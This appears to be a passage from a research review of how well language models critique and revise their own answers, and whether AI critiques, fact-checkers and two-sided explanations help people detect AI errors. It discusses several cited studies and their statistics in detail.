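Stav and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy each of BBEH's 23 tasks was to verify. Again, the easier a task was to verify, the more revision tended to help (a rank correlation of 0.65). Accuracy rose by 13.4 points on a puzzle about who is lying and fell by 4.3 on film recommendations, where there is little to check an answer against. In the word game Codenames, which also has no clear right answer, Claude Haiku replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns and its score fell. The other four models improved at Codenames, so the drop seems specific to one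 model on one task.

Some of the gains may not come from critique. The second pass gives the model more computation, and Stav and colleagues did not test whether the same amount used for a longer first answer, or for several independent ones, would work as well. On the open-ended BBEH questions, the first prompt also described the model as a "short-answer engine", whereas the revision prompt called for reasoning. If the first answers contained less working, some of the improvement came from the extra reasoning. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) offers some evidence that critique itself contributes. In most settings, revision worked better with a separate critique stage than without one, especially for weaker models.

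Zhang's wider survey covered 29 open-weight models on three tests. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 on the yes/no questions. Some other combinations improved greatly. Llama-3.1-8B went from 17.4% to 43.0% on school maths problems, even though revision made 19% of its right answers wrong.

Those large gains call for some caution because the starting scores are oddly low. Zhang reports that Qwen2.5-7B solved only 21.7% of the maths problems at first, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 91.9% for what appears to be the same model on the same test. The most likely reason is that the first answers were cut off or came in a format the scoring program could not read. If so, a second pass could raise the score without correcting any reasoning. Zhang warns that such details can change the results, and could recheck the original records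 for only two of the 82 combinations.

Instead of revising every answer, a model can revise only those that a classifier predicts will improve. Zhang trained classifiers to predict this from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. With Qwen2.5-7B on the yes/no questions, accuracy was 80.8% at first, 72.3% if the model revised every answer, and 86.0% if it revised only those the classifier selected. With another model, on questions about cause and correlation, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the classifier blocked the useful revisions and accuracy stayed at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory. Training such a classifier also requires questions with known answers.

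### Can the critic find the mistake?

A model may fail to correct itself because it can't find the mistake or because it can't fix it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, studied the first problem by having Qwen2.5-72B criticise maths solutions written by other models. When it saw only the problem and the solution, it often approved wrong steps and gave misleading feedback, which Tang and colleagues call "rubber-stamping". When it also had a correct reference solution and had to analyse it first, it found and corrected errors that it had previously missed.

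They illustrate this contrast with examples and don't give a rate for each critic. They measure the difference less directly, by fine-tuning copies of the model on each critic's critiques of the same problems and then testing the copies without reference solutions. The original model produced a correct solution after its critique 53.0% of the time. This rose to about 55.1% after training on the direct critic's output and 58.3% after training on the output of the critic with references. Training on critiques written with reference solutions therefore helped the model even when it had no references.

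A model criticising a solution can miss the mistake even when it is given the correct answer. Sometimes the model approved every step and then rejected the final answer, presumably because it didn't match the reference. To remove such critiques, Tang and colleagues kept only those whose corrected solution passed a further check by the model, which left about half of the 665,000 critiques.

Training also helped much less when the model criticised its own work. It raised the rate of correct answers after critique from 39.7% to 50.0% on deliberately wrong solutions, but only from 61.7% to 62.9% on the model's own solutions. The comparison isn't quite fair, since many of the model's own solutions were already right and left less to correct. But a chatbot has to criticise its own solutions when a user asks it to check itself.

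Tools can find a model's mistakes, but the model still has to act on the results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which models check whether the web links they cite work. In the final responses, 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links were dead, compared with 7.5% for the smaller GPT-5-nano in preliminary tests. GPT-5-nano called the checking tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, and some fabricated links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction.

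*CCTU* (2026), a test of whether models can use software tools while obeying a set of rules, also found that models often fail to use the feedback they receive. Models got a detailed report whenever they broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.6 then corrected 65% of its errors, every other model corrected fewer than 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%.

### Does self-critique correct the model's confidence?

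A critique that doesn't correct a wrong answer could still help by making the model less confident in it. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in two ways in *CritiCal*. In prompted self-critique, the model reread the question and its earlier reasoning, looked for ambiguities and gaps, and gave a new answer with a new confidence score. In the other method, also called CritiCal, they fine-tuned the model on GPT-4o's critiques of its answers to 2,000 questions. GPT-4o saw the correct answer to each question and explained whether the model's confidence was too high, too low or about right.

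The next table gives results for two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and R1-Distill-7B, on yes/no questions that require several facts, such as whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal. R1-Distill-7B is a Qwen model of the same size trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. For comparison, Zong and colleagues also trained each model on confidence scores alone, 80% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones. A lower calibration error (ECE) and a higher AUC are better.

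| Model | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No critique | 65.1% | 0.226 | 0.612 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted self-critique | 62.9% | 0.238 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Training on confidence scores | 66.4% | 0.193 | 0.629 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Training on critiques | 69.0% | 0.179 | 0.644 |
| R1-Distill-7B | No critique | 58.5% | 0.261 | 0.559 |
| R1-Distill-7B | Prompted self-critique | 57.6% | 0.278 | 0.541 |
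| R1-Distill-7B | Training on confidence scores | 61.1% | 0.235 | 0.597 |
| R1-Distill-7B | Training on critiques | 66.8% | 0.176 | 0.630 |

In shorter experiments, prompted self-critique made every measure slightly worse. In longer experiments with four models and up to five rounds of critique, it did not notably improve accuracy. On average, calibration got worse on factual questions and improved slightly on mathematics. Repeating the critique didn't reliably lower the models' confidence, which fell from round to round for Llama but rose for Qwen.

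Training on critiques worked much better on these questions, but they were its best case. It made almost no difference to calibration on simple factual comparisons, and it helped less on mathematics. R1-Distill-7B's AUC on the maths problems was still only 0.33 after training, so wrong answers usually got higher confidence scores than right ones. Training on bare scores also produced part of the improvement in the table, which suggests that some of the benefit came from learning which answers had been wrong. CritiCal is a method for developers, because users can't retrain a chatbot through prompts.

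### What does a critique prompt add to a reasoning model?

Reasoning models often check their work without being asked, writing remarks such as "Wait, I made a mistake" in their traces and then trying again. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by planting an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of the trace and letting the model continue. The experiments used three models distilled from R1 and a small model, Qwen3-4B.

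On school maths problems, the R1 models openly corrected the planted error in fewer than 6% of cases, but in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right final answer after the trace had reached a wrong conclusion. Qwen3-4B corrected the error within the trace 43% of the time, and 82% of the time on harder problems. Models also gave right answers after wrong traces on newly written problems that they could not have memorised. In these cases the trace is a poor explanation of the answer because it leads to a different one.

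Models recovered from their own mistakes far less often than from planted ones. When Phan and colleagues planted no error, models followed a wrong trace with a right answer on at most 1.9% of all questions, or no more than about 11% of the wrong traces for any model on either set of problems. A model can easily recognise a planted slip like 3 + 4 = 6, but its own mistakes probably come from something it misread or doesn't know, so it is likely to repeat them when it checks.

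To prompt further checking, Phan and colleagues also added the word "Wait" each time a model was about to stop reasoning, which made it continue. This improved every model's accuracy, but only in tests that started from faulty reasoning supplied by the researchers. They did not test whether it helps a model that has made its own mistakes.

They had more success prompting the checking behaviour by changing the model's internal activity. They compared that activity during silent recoveries with the activity in ordinary correct runs, then added the difference while the model worked. On one test of mathematical reasoning, the share of wrong solutions in which the models found the error rose by about five percentage points. In some cases the change also made Qwen3-4B reject more correct solutions, much as "Are you sure?" had done with Llama3-8B. The gains on ordinary problems were modest. The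 largest R1 model's score on a 30-question maths competition rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, a difference of one question.

Explicitly asking reasoning models to revise their answers has mixed results. In Zhang's survey, a 14-billion-parameter R1 model gained 6.5 points on school maths, while Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers but changed 31 right ones to wrong, reducing its correct answers from 1,220 to 1,216. About half of Phi's first reasoning traces were cut off by the length limit, so its result doesn't measure what revision adds to completed reasoning.

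The Gemini results come closer to how people use these models. On both kinds of BBEH question, critique and revision raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 1 to 1.5 points. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model has little left to gain, either because its first answers are already good or because it corrects itself while reasoning. The first explanation doesn't fit HLE, where Gemini 2.5 Pro got two-thirds of the questions wrong. Revision corrected 16% of the wrong answers but made 27% of the right ones wrong, for a net gain of 1.2 points that was not statistically significant.

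## Do people judge better when they see an AI's critique?

A critique can help a reader even if the model never changes its answer. Someone who reads an answer that wrongly places Los Angeles further west than Reno has little reason to doubt it. If a critique beside the answer points out that the Californian coast slants to the south-east, the reader knows what to look up and doesn't have to work out which step to doubt, which is usually harder than checking one.

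A critique can also make people's judgment worse. If its only complaint is that the answer left out the distance between the two cities, a reader may conclude that the AI looked for serious faults and found none. If the critique makes a false objection to a correct answer, the reader may reject that answer.

False objections do more damage when the model is usually right. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a critic objects to 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 18 of the 90 right ones. Most of the 26 answers with objections are right. A reader who rejected all 26 would judge 80 answers correctly, ten fewer than a reader who accepted every answer. A reader who could properly check those 26, about a quarter of the answers, would judge 98 correctly.

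### A model's critiques of its own summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. Paid workers then wrote as many criticisms as they could of summaries of long passages. Some workers had no help, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by its estimate of how helpful each was, and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries came from the same model, from people trying to write good ones, or from people who had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot.

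Workers who saw an AI's critiques found about 50% more faults. They found something to criticise in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without the critiques. Their average quality rating for the model's summaries was 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 without the critiques. Most of the extra criticisms were minor, but workers also found more serious faults.

The planted flaws offered a way to check whether workers simply accepted whatever the model proposed. Workers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms written with help to be valid, about the same as the 73% for those written without it. But workers with help wrote more criticisms, so they also wrote more invalid ones, roughly 0.39 per summary compared with 0.23.

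Workers were asked to find faults, so their lower ratings of the model's summaries could reflect better judgment or excessive suspicion. The results don't show whether they would have accepted good summaries and rejected bad ones. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models' yes/no judgments of whether an answer was flawed drew on knowledge missing from their written critiques. A model's failure to write a convincing critique is therefore only weak evidence that the answer is sound.

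When workers read the model's own summaries, the same model had written both the answer and the critique, so this part of the experiment tests self-critique. But the model had been trained on critiques written by the same pool of workers, unlike an ordinary chatbot that is simply prompted to criticise itself. The readers also had experience of the task. None of the studies reported here compares which answers lay readers accept when they see the same answers with and without the model's own critique. The closest evidence is the small think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues, in which follow-up prompts rarely changed anyone's answer, but it had no control group.

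### Real bugs and invented ones

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a separate model for critiquing computer code. It started from the same partly trained model as ChatGPT but then had its own training. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and rated critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that contractors would rate highly.

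In the tests, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each example. Some wrote a critique from scratch, while others started from CriticGPT's critique and could cut, edit or add to it. Other contractors rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

Contractors with CriticGPT's help wrote substantially more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, though no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. The contractors helped by removing false alarms. CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than contractors working alone, and contractors using its critiques did so at a rate between the two. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time. That is a more modest overall benefit than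 the other results might suggest, since 50% would presumably mean no difference.

Thoroughness and false alarms tend to rise together, because a longer list of objections is more likely to include both a real bug and an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score}=\text{predicted quality}+\lambda\times\text{number of passages criticised}$$

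A larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but include more spurious objections. The researchers did not know which setting would help human reviewers most.

All the code in these tests contained a known bug, so the results don't show how often a false alarm makes someone reject correct code. Another experiment came closer to measuring this. CriticGPT criticised answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly not code, that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second reviewer gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

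The comparison probably overstates how much reading a critique helped. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT objected to, which were likely to be worse than average. Some contractors may also have believed false objections. In the other 76% of cases, the critique led to no substantial change, so a reader who rejected every answer that drew an objection would have discarded many acceptable ones.

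### Evidence without a verdict

People can rely too much on an AI critic, just as they can on the AI it critiques. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, looked for a way to avoid this as part of Google DeepMind's work on "amplified oversight", which uses AI to help people supervise AI systems that may become more capable than humans. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, with help from a separately trained AI fact-checker. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

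Across 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people without help 75.1%. To measure the fact-checker's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and calculated how often the usable runs agreed with the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of people 71.3%. The experiment on AI assistance concentrated on these sentences, where people had the most to contribute and the AI's advice was least reliable.

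One group judged the sentences without help, and nine others each saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The groups averaged 72 people. Search results with selected quotations raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023), and no other version produced a statistically significant improvement. With nine versions tested, a single result at this level is only moderate evidence.

Splitting the results by whether the fact-checker's verdict was right helps explain the difference. When the verdict was right, people shown quotations and search results were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for unassisted people. When it was wrong, they were 64.0% accurate, compared with 61.5%, which was not a significant difference. (The two figures for unassisted people would average about 67%, not the published 69.3%, so the eight-point gain may be too large.) People who also saw the reasoning and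 verdicts reached 86% when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted people, despite repeated warnings in the interface that the material could be misleading. Showing outputs that argued for opposite verdicts neither helped nor harmed.

These effects changed with practice. In a later round, people without help improved to 82.7% on all sentences. On the difficult ones, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy. An assistant that helps beginners may therefore make people who do the task every day less accurate.

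Jain and colleagues also combined the fact-checker with human judges, accepting its more confident verdicts and leaving the other sentences to a majority vote of the judges. The combination was 89.3% accurate when the judges had no help and 91.3% accurate when they saw quotations. But the unassisted votes came from the first round, whereas judges who saw quotations could have taken part in earlier rounds. Practice may explain some of the gain, especially since the combination reached 90.3% with unassisted judges in the later round.

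### An untested devil's advocate

Developers increasingly use language models to turn the output of older explanation tools into readable prose. Two common tools, SHAP and LIME, score how much each input contributed to a prediction. Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, worry that fluent prose makes predictions sound more plausible without making them easier to question. They propose instructing the language model to act as a "devil's advocate" that challenges the prediction and its explanation. Their seven prompting strategies are:

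- **Uncertainty awareness:** state how uncertain the prediction is and when its explanation might be unreliable.
- **Alternative explanations:** present competing interpretations, for example when SHAP and LIME disagree about which input matters most.
- **Bias detection:** look for unfair differences between groups and alert the user.
- **Counterfactual thinking:** show how small changes to the inputs would change the prediction.
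- **Scrutinize assumptions:** ask users who disagree with a prediction to reconsider their own assumptions.
- **Explanation audit:** point out the limits of the explanation tool, such as SHAP's assumption that inputs are independent of one another.
- **User-calibrated depth:** adjust the amount of detail to the user's expertise.

Suh and colleagues had not tested these strategies on users and say that empirical evaluation is needed. They cite an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which groups used a language model as a devil's advocate when discussing an AI's recommendations. The groups found the devil's advocate useful, but that doesn't show that the proposed prompts would improve people's decisions.

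At least two of the strategies could backfire. The prompt about assumptions applies when a user disagrees with the AI, so it could lead someone who was right to reject a prediction to accept it. The example for uncertainty is a warning that the "decision boundary is unstable", meaning that a slight change in the inputs could flip the prediction. A language model with no measurements of this would have to guess, and could give a false warning.

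### When the AI criticises the person's reasoning

People can make mistakes when they decide whether to accept an AI's answer. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) tested an AI that criticised the person's argument and never showed its own answer. They asked 402 people to place houses in one of three price bands: under $100,000, $100,000 to $200,000, or over $200,000. Participants had eight facts about each house, such as its living area, age and kitchen quality.

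The researchers randomly assigned people to four conditions. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's prediction with its confidence and the facts that had influenced it most, or saw evidence for and against every price band without a prediction. The remaining participants received criticism of their own reasoning, which worked as follows:

1. The participant chose a price band, ticked the facts that supported the choice, and gave a confidence rating.
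2. The AI, a simple statistical model trained on past sales, calculated the probability of that band from the ticked facts alone. It then recalculated the probability with another fact added:

$$\Delta=P(\text{chosen band}\mid\text{ticked facts and new fact})-P(\text{chosen band}\mid\text{ticked facts})$$

3. If the probability rose or fell by more than four percentage points, the program asked how the new fact would change the participant's own confidence. Only then did it show the AI's estimate and a matching figure from the sales data.
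4. The program repeated this process for ticked facts that weakened the participant's case, and for the strongest case for a different band. Participants could revise their answers after each stage.

The program filled in fixed message templates, so the study did not test critiques written by a language model. The table compares people who received criticism with those who saw the AI's prediction.

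| Measure | AI's prediction shown | Person's reasoning criticised |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| Underreliance | 20.2% | 28.1% |
| Mental demand (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 3.89 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Each participant judged ten houses with assistance, and the AI was correct for eight of them. On average, criticism prevented about 0.25 agreements with a wrong prediction per person, but also about 0.63 agreements with a right one. At the same rates, it would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 62% of the time. That estimate overstates the benefit of criticism, because a person who avoids the AI's wrong band can still choose the other wrong one.

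The accuracy results were consistent with this. People who saw the prediction or the evidence for every band were significantly more accurate than people working alone, but people who received criticism were not.

Overreliance also has an unusual meaning here, because participants who received criticism never saw the AI's prediction. Their overreliance rate is how often they chose the same wrong band as the AI. Some of the reduction may have come from hiding the prediction rather than from the criticism. Participants who saw evidence for every band allow a partial check, since the prediction was hidden from them too. Tian and colleagues report a significant reduction in overreliance only in comparison with participants who saw the prediction. However, when their first choice differed from the AI's, participants who received criticism switched to the AI's band 24% of the time, compared with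 39% for those who saw evidence for every band.

Overreliance fell significantly only among participants who knew more about the housing market, had a university degree, or described themselves as very familiar with AI. This fits the idea that people need some knowledge to use a critique, but the researchers compared many subgroups, so a new experiment would have to confirm it.

Participants who received criticism reported more effort than those in any other condition. When asked whether they would rather have had the AI's prediction, 75 of the 102 who gave a valid answer said yes and 22 preferred the criticism. Some complained of too much information, and others said the criticism made them doubt their own answers more.

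## Do arguments for and against an answer help people spot errors?

A critique gives readers reasons to doubt an answer. A for-and-against explanation also gives them reasons to accept it and leaves them to weigh the two sides. Some papers call this a "dual" or "contrastive" explanation, although "contrastive" can also mean explaining why the model chose its answer over one named alternative.

For the question about Los Angeles and Reno, a prompt might read:

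> Question: Which is further west, Los Angeles or Reno?
>
> Proposed answer: Los Angeles.
>
> In up to 250 words, give the best reasons to think this answer is right. Then, in up to 250 words, give the best reasons to think it is wrong.

A good argument against the answer would give the two longitudes or mention the slant of the coast. Warning that the answer would be wrong if someone had misread the map is a poor argument, because it applies to any answer about a map and gives the reader nothing to check.

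Palod and colleagues used a single prompt, much like this one, to ask why the answer "might be correct" and why it "might be incorrect". Participants saw both sets of reasons below the AI's answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used one prompt to tell ChatGPT to explain why a claim was true and another to tell it to explain why the same claim was false. Participants saw the two replies side by side, with no overall verdict. The wording may well matter, because asking why an answer "might be" incorrect encourages the model to list possible errors, whereas telling it to explain why a true claim is false encourages it to make something up.

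Both methods produce an objection to every answer, so readers can't tell whether an answer is wrong from the presence of an objection and have to judge how good the objection is. Another approach uses two separately trained models and shows the second model's reasons only when it gives a different answer. If the models disagree on a yes/no question, one of them must be wrong, so readers know there is an error before they read either argument. But they get no warning if both models make the same mistake.

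Early results with two-sided arguments were discouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people arguments for two competing answers, one right and one wrong. People did about as well without the arguments. Earlier research had found the same with a single round of arguments, and adding a round of counter-arguments made no difference.

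### Fact-checking with ChatGPT

Si and colleagues tested for-and-against explanations on 200 claims, half of them true, that people had written from Wikipedia in order to fool others. Each of 80 online workers judged 20 claims. The researchers divided the workers into five groups of 16, who saw:

- the claim alone;
- the claim and the ten most relevant paragraphs that a search program found in Wikipedia;
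- the claim and a one-sided explanation, in which ChatGPT gave its verdict and its reasons;
- the claim and ChatGPT's arguments for and against it;
- the claim, the ten paragraphs and the one-sided explanation.

ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, had the same ten paragraphs when it wrote its explanations. Its one-sided verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. The table divides the claims by whether that verdict was right, even for groups that never saw it.

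| What participants saw | Participants' accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Participants' accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, people who read its one-sided explanation judged the claim correctly only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. Showing people arguments for and against a claim raised their accuracy in these cases to 56%, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when ChatGPT was right. Both changes were statistically significant.

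ChatGPT was right much more often than it was wrong, so the loss outweighed the gain. People were right 74% of the time overall with one-sided explanations, while the figures for two-sided explanations average about 69%. At these rates, two-sided explanations would do better only if the AI were right less than 60% of the time.

Hiding the AI's answer may account for some of the fall in overreliance, as in the house-price experiment. On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, people who saw both sides did only slightly better than people who saw no evidence, so the second argument seems mainly to have undone the harm of the first.

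People did not do significantly better with arguments for and against than with the Wikipedia paragraphs, whether ChatGPT's verdict was right or wrong. They took about 2.5 minutes per claim with the paragraphs, compared with 1 minute with a one-sided explanation. With both, they took 2.7 minutes and did not do significantly better than with the paragraphs alone.

### How readers chose a side

When participants explained their decisions, those who saw both sides most often said they had compared how convincing the two arguments were (41.8% of cases). This comparison works when one argument is visibly bad. For example, one true claim said that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. Arguing against it, ChatGPT treated proposals for future missions as proof that other spacecraft had already been there. It also argued that having 14 known moons contradicted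 having more than 13, which a reader can reject without knowing any astronomy.

Other arguments gave readers much less basis for judging a claim. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre's 2,326 wins ranked third in major league history. The argument for the claim was again that he ranked third, and the argument against it was that he ranked fifth. Both cited Wikipedia. The argument against was right, but a reader who didn't know baseball would have had to look up Torre's rank to find that out.

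In 26.9% of cases, participants noticed that the arguments for and against a claim had reached the same conclusion. One claim referred to "the only verified original sled prop" from the film *Citizen Kane*, but even when arguing for it, ChatGPT acknowledged that there was more than one sled. Sometimes ChatGPT called a claim true when prompted to explain why it was false. These failures helped readers because they suggested that ChatGPT couldn't make a good case for the wrong side. A newer model might argue the wrong side better, which would remove this clue.

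People who read either kind of explanation were less confident than people who read the Wikipedia paragraphs, both when they were right and when they were wrong. The explanations therefore seem to have made them more cautious in general. With 16 people per group, the experiment can detect only fairly large effects.

### When a second model disagrees

In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024) tested the two-model approach. Participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, whose writers had seen only the hotel's name and website. People working alone are right at most about 62% of the time on this task. The main model, a simple statistical classifier, was right 87% of the time, and a small neural network was right 79% of the time.

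The two models disagreed on 32 of the test reviews, about a tenth of the total. Reingold and colleagues chose 20 of these, including 8 that the main model had got wrong, and showed them to 178 people in four groups. Everyone saw the main model's prediction. The groups differed in what else they saw:

- nothing else;
- highlighting on the words that supported the prediction;
- the same highlighting, followed by the second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported it;
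- highlighting from the main model alone, in one colour for words that suggested a genuine review and another for words that suggested a fake.

People who saw the second model's disagreement accepted significantly fewer wrong predictions than people who saw only supporting words. They also accepted fewer than people who saw one model's evidence for both sides, which suggests that evidence for both sides was not enough by itself to produce this result. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the second model's evidence from the effect of being told that another model disagreed. A few participants said they followed whichever model had more words highlighted.

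Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reingold and colleagues argue that accuracy would have fallen if dissent had only made people reject correct predictions. They are right, but accuracy could hardly have changed much with these 20 reviews. Someone who accepted every prediction would have been right 60% of the time, and the longer version of the study, *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), reports that 45 people without AI help were right 61% of the time.

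Even indiscriminate suspicion would have lowered accuracy only slightly. If dissent made people reject an extra 15% of the main model's predictions, whether right or wrong, each person would reject an average of 1.8 more right predictions and 1.2 more wrong ones. Accuracy would fall by only three percentage points, which is probably too little to detect with about 45 people per group. If accuracy really did stay the same, people must have rejected one more right prediction for every extra wrong one.

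People without AI help, who never saw the main model's predictions, scored 0.115 for agreement with it, on a scale where zero is the agreement expected by chance. People who saw one explanation scored 0.34, while people who saw the dissent scored about as low as those without AI help. The people who saw the dissent seem to have relied on their own judgment. This was reasonable because the model was right on only 60% of the reviews, but it doesn't show that they could tell which predictions were wrong.

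In ordinary use, most reviews would come with no dissent. Reingold and colleagues trained additional models, some of them specifically to disagree with the main one, but these corrected only 28% to 40% of its mistakes, so readers would have had no warning about the rest. The researchers also produced dissent on chosen reviews by retraining a model until it gave the opposite prediction. With a neural network, this worked for roughly 80% of reviews. But dissent that someone can produce on demand is no longer a sign of error, so readers would again have to judge the arguments themselves, as they do when one model argues both sides.

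### Judging answers to exam problems

In their experiment with R1's exam answers, Palod and colleagues tested which explanations help people judge answers they can't easily check. The participants were high school graduates. Each judged four right and four wrong answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's institutes of technology. Everyone saw the same four problems, plus four drawn at random from a larger set. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

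Each of the five groups had about 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other groups also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, a one-sided explanation, or reasons for and against the answer. The one-sided explanation and each half of the two-sided one were each limited to 250 words.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
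|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Summary of reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |

The accuracy figures come from the appendix and are consistent with the acceptance rates. The main text gives slightly different figures for some groups, and gives 60.4% for both the full trace and the reasons for and against.

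Palod and colleagues' own results contradict their conclusion that the two-sided explanation was the only one that helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With half the answers wrong, a reader's accuracy is $\frac{1}{2}+\frac{r-w}{2}$, where $r$ is the share of right answers the reader accepts and $w$ is the share of wrong answers the reader accepts. Accuracy therefore depends only on the difference between $r$ and $w$.

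That difference was 20.8 percentage points with reasons for and against and 21.0 with the full reasoning trace. People who saw the trace accepted more answers of both kinds but were just as good at telling the two kinds apart. The difference was 16.0 points with a one-sided explanation, 15.0 with a summary, and 6.2 with the answer alone.

People who saw a reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation (75.0% against 60.4%), but about as many wrong ones. Palod and colleagues nevertheless say that traces made people accept more answers whether they were right or wrong. People who saw a summary accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer, though Palod and colleagues say only the two-sided explanation had this effect. In this experiment, only the one-sided explanation went with greater acceptance of wrong answers, and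 the increase was less than four points.

When people rated the trace as helpful, they accepted more answers (86.7%, versus 35.6% when they didn't) but were right less often (55.8% versus 66.7%). With reasons for and against, by contrast, they were right more often when they found the explanation helpful (64.0% versus 50.9%). However, they gave these ratings after judging the answer, so someone who had accepted it may have been more inclined to call the explanation helpful.

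### Could the difference be due to chance?

The main evidence for two-sided explanations is that people accepted 46.9% of wrong answers when given reasons for and against, compared with 58.0% when given a one-sided explanation. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers. If every judgment were independent, the 11-point difference would have a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, so the real effect could range from a 25-point reduction to a small increase.

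The judgments were not independent, because each person made several. Someone who trusts AI in general may accept all four wrong answers, so four judgments from one person usually provide less information than one from each of four people. Allowing for this would normally widen the margin of error.

In their appendix, Palod and colleagues use a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems. In this model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with reasons for and against (95% interval 1.11 to 2.70, p = 0.017). This difference is statistically significant, but the experiment doesn't establish that giving reasons for and against reduces acceptance of wrong answers compared with giving the answer alone (p = 0.156).

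The significant result deserves some caution too. Its interval is narrower than the one (about 0.9 to 2.7) from a simple calculation that treats every judgment as independent. One would expect it to be wider, and Palod and colleagues do not explain why it isn't. The interval for their separate estimate of the effect's size includes zero. They also compared the two-sided explanation with four alternatives, and a standard correction for four comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125.

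In the same statistical model, people were more accurate with reasons for and against than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and their accuracy was not detectably different from that with the full trace (p = 0.933). The first result would not be significant after the correction either. The experiment is therefore a reason to run a larger one, with enough people to measure an effect of about ten points.

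### Does it depend on what the reader knows?

Before seeing each of R1's answers, participants said whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. The table gives accuracy first, then false trust.

| What participants saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% / 29.2% | 47.4% / 51.0% | 46.7% / 54.3% |
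| One-sided explanation | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 51.2% / 53.6% |
| Reasons for and against | 61.5% / 28.6% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 56.7% / 45.9% |
| Summary of reasoning trace | 79.2% / 21.4% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% |
| Full reasoning trace | 63.6% / 33.3% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% |

Reasons for and against worked best for people who thought they might be able to solve the problem. This makes sense, because they knew enough to follow an objection but still needed to be given one. For people who could not solve the problem, however, the full trace led to higher accuracy and lower false trust.

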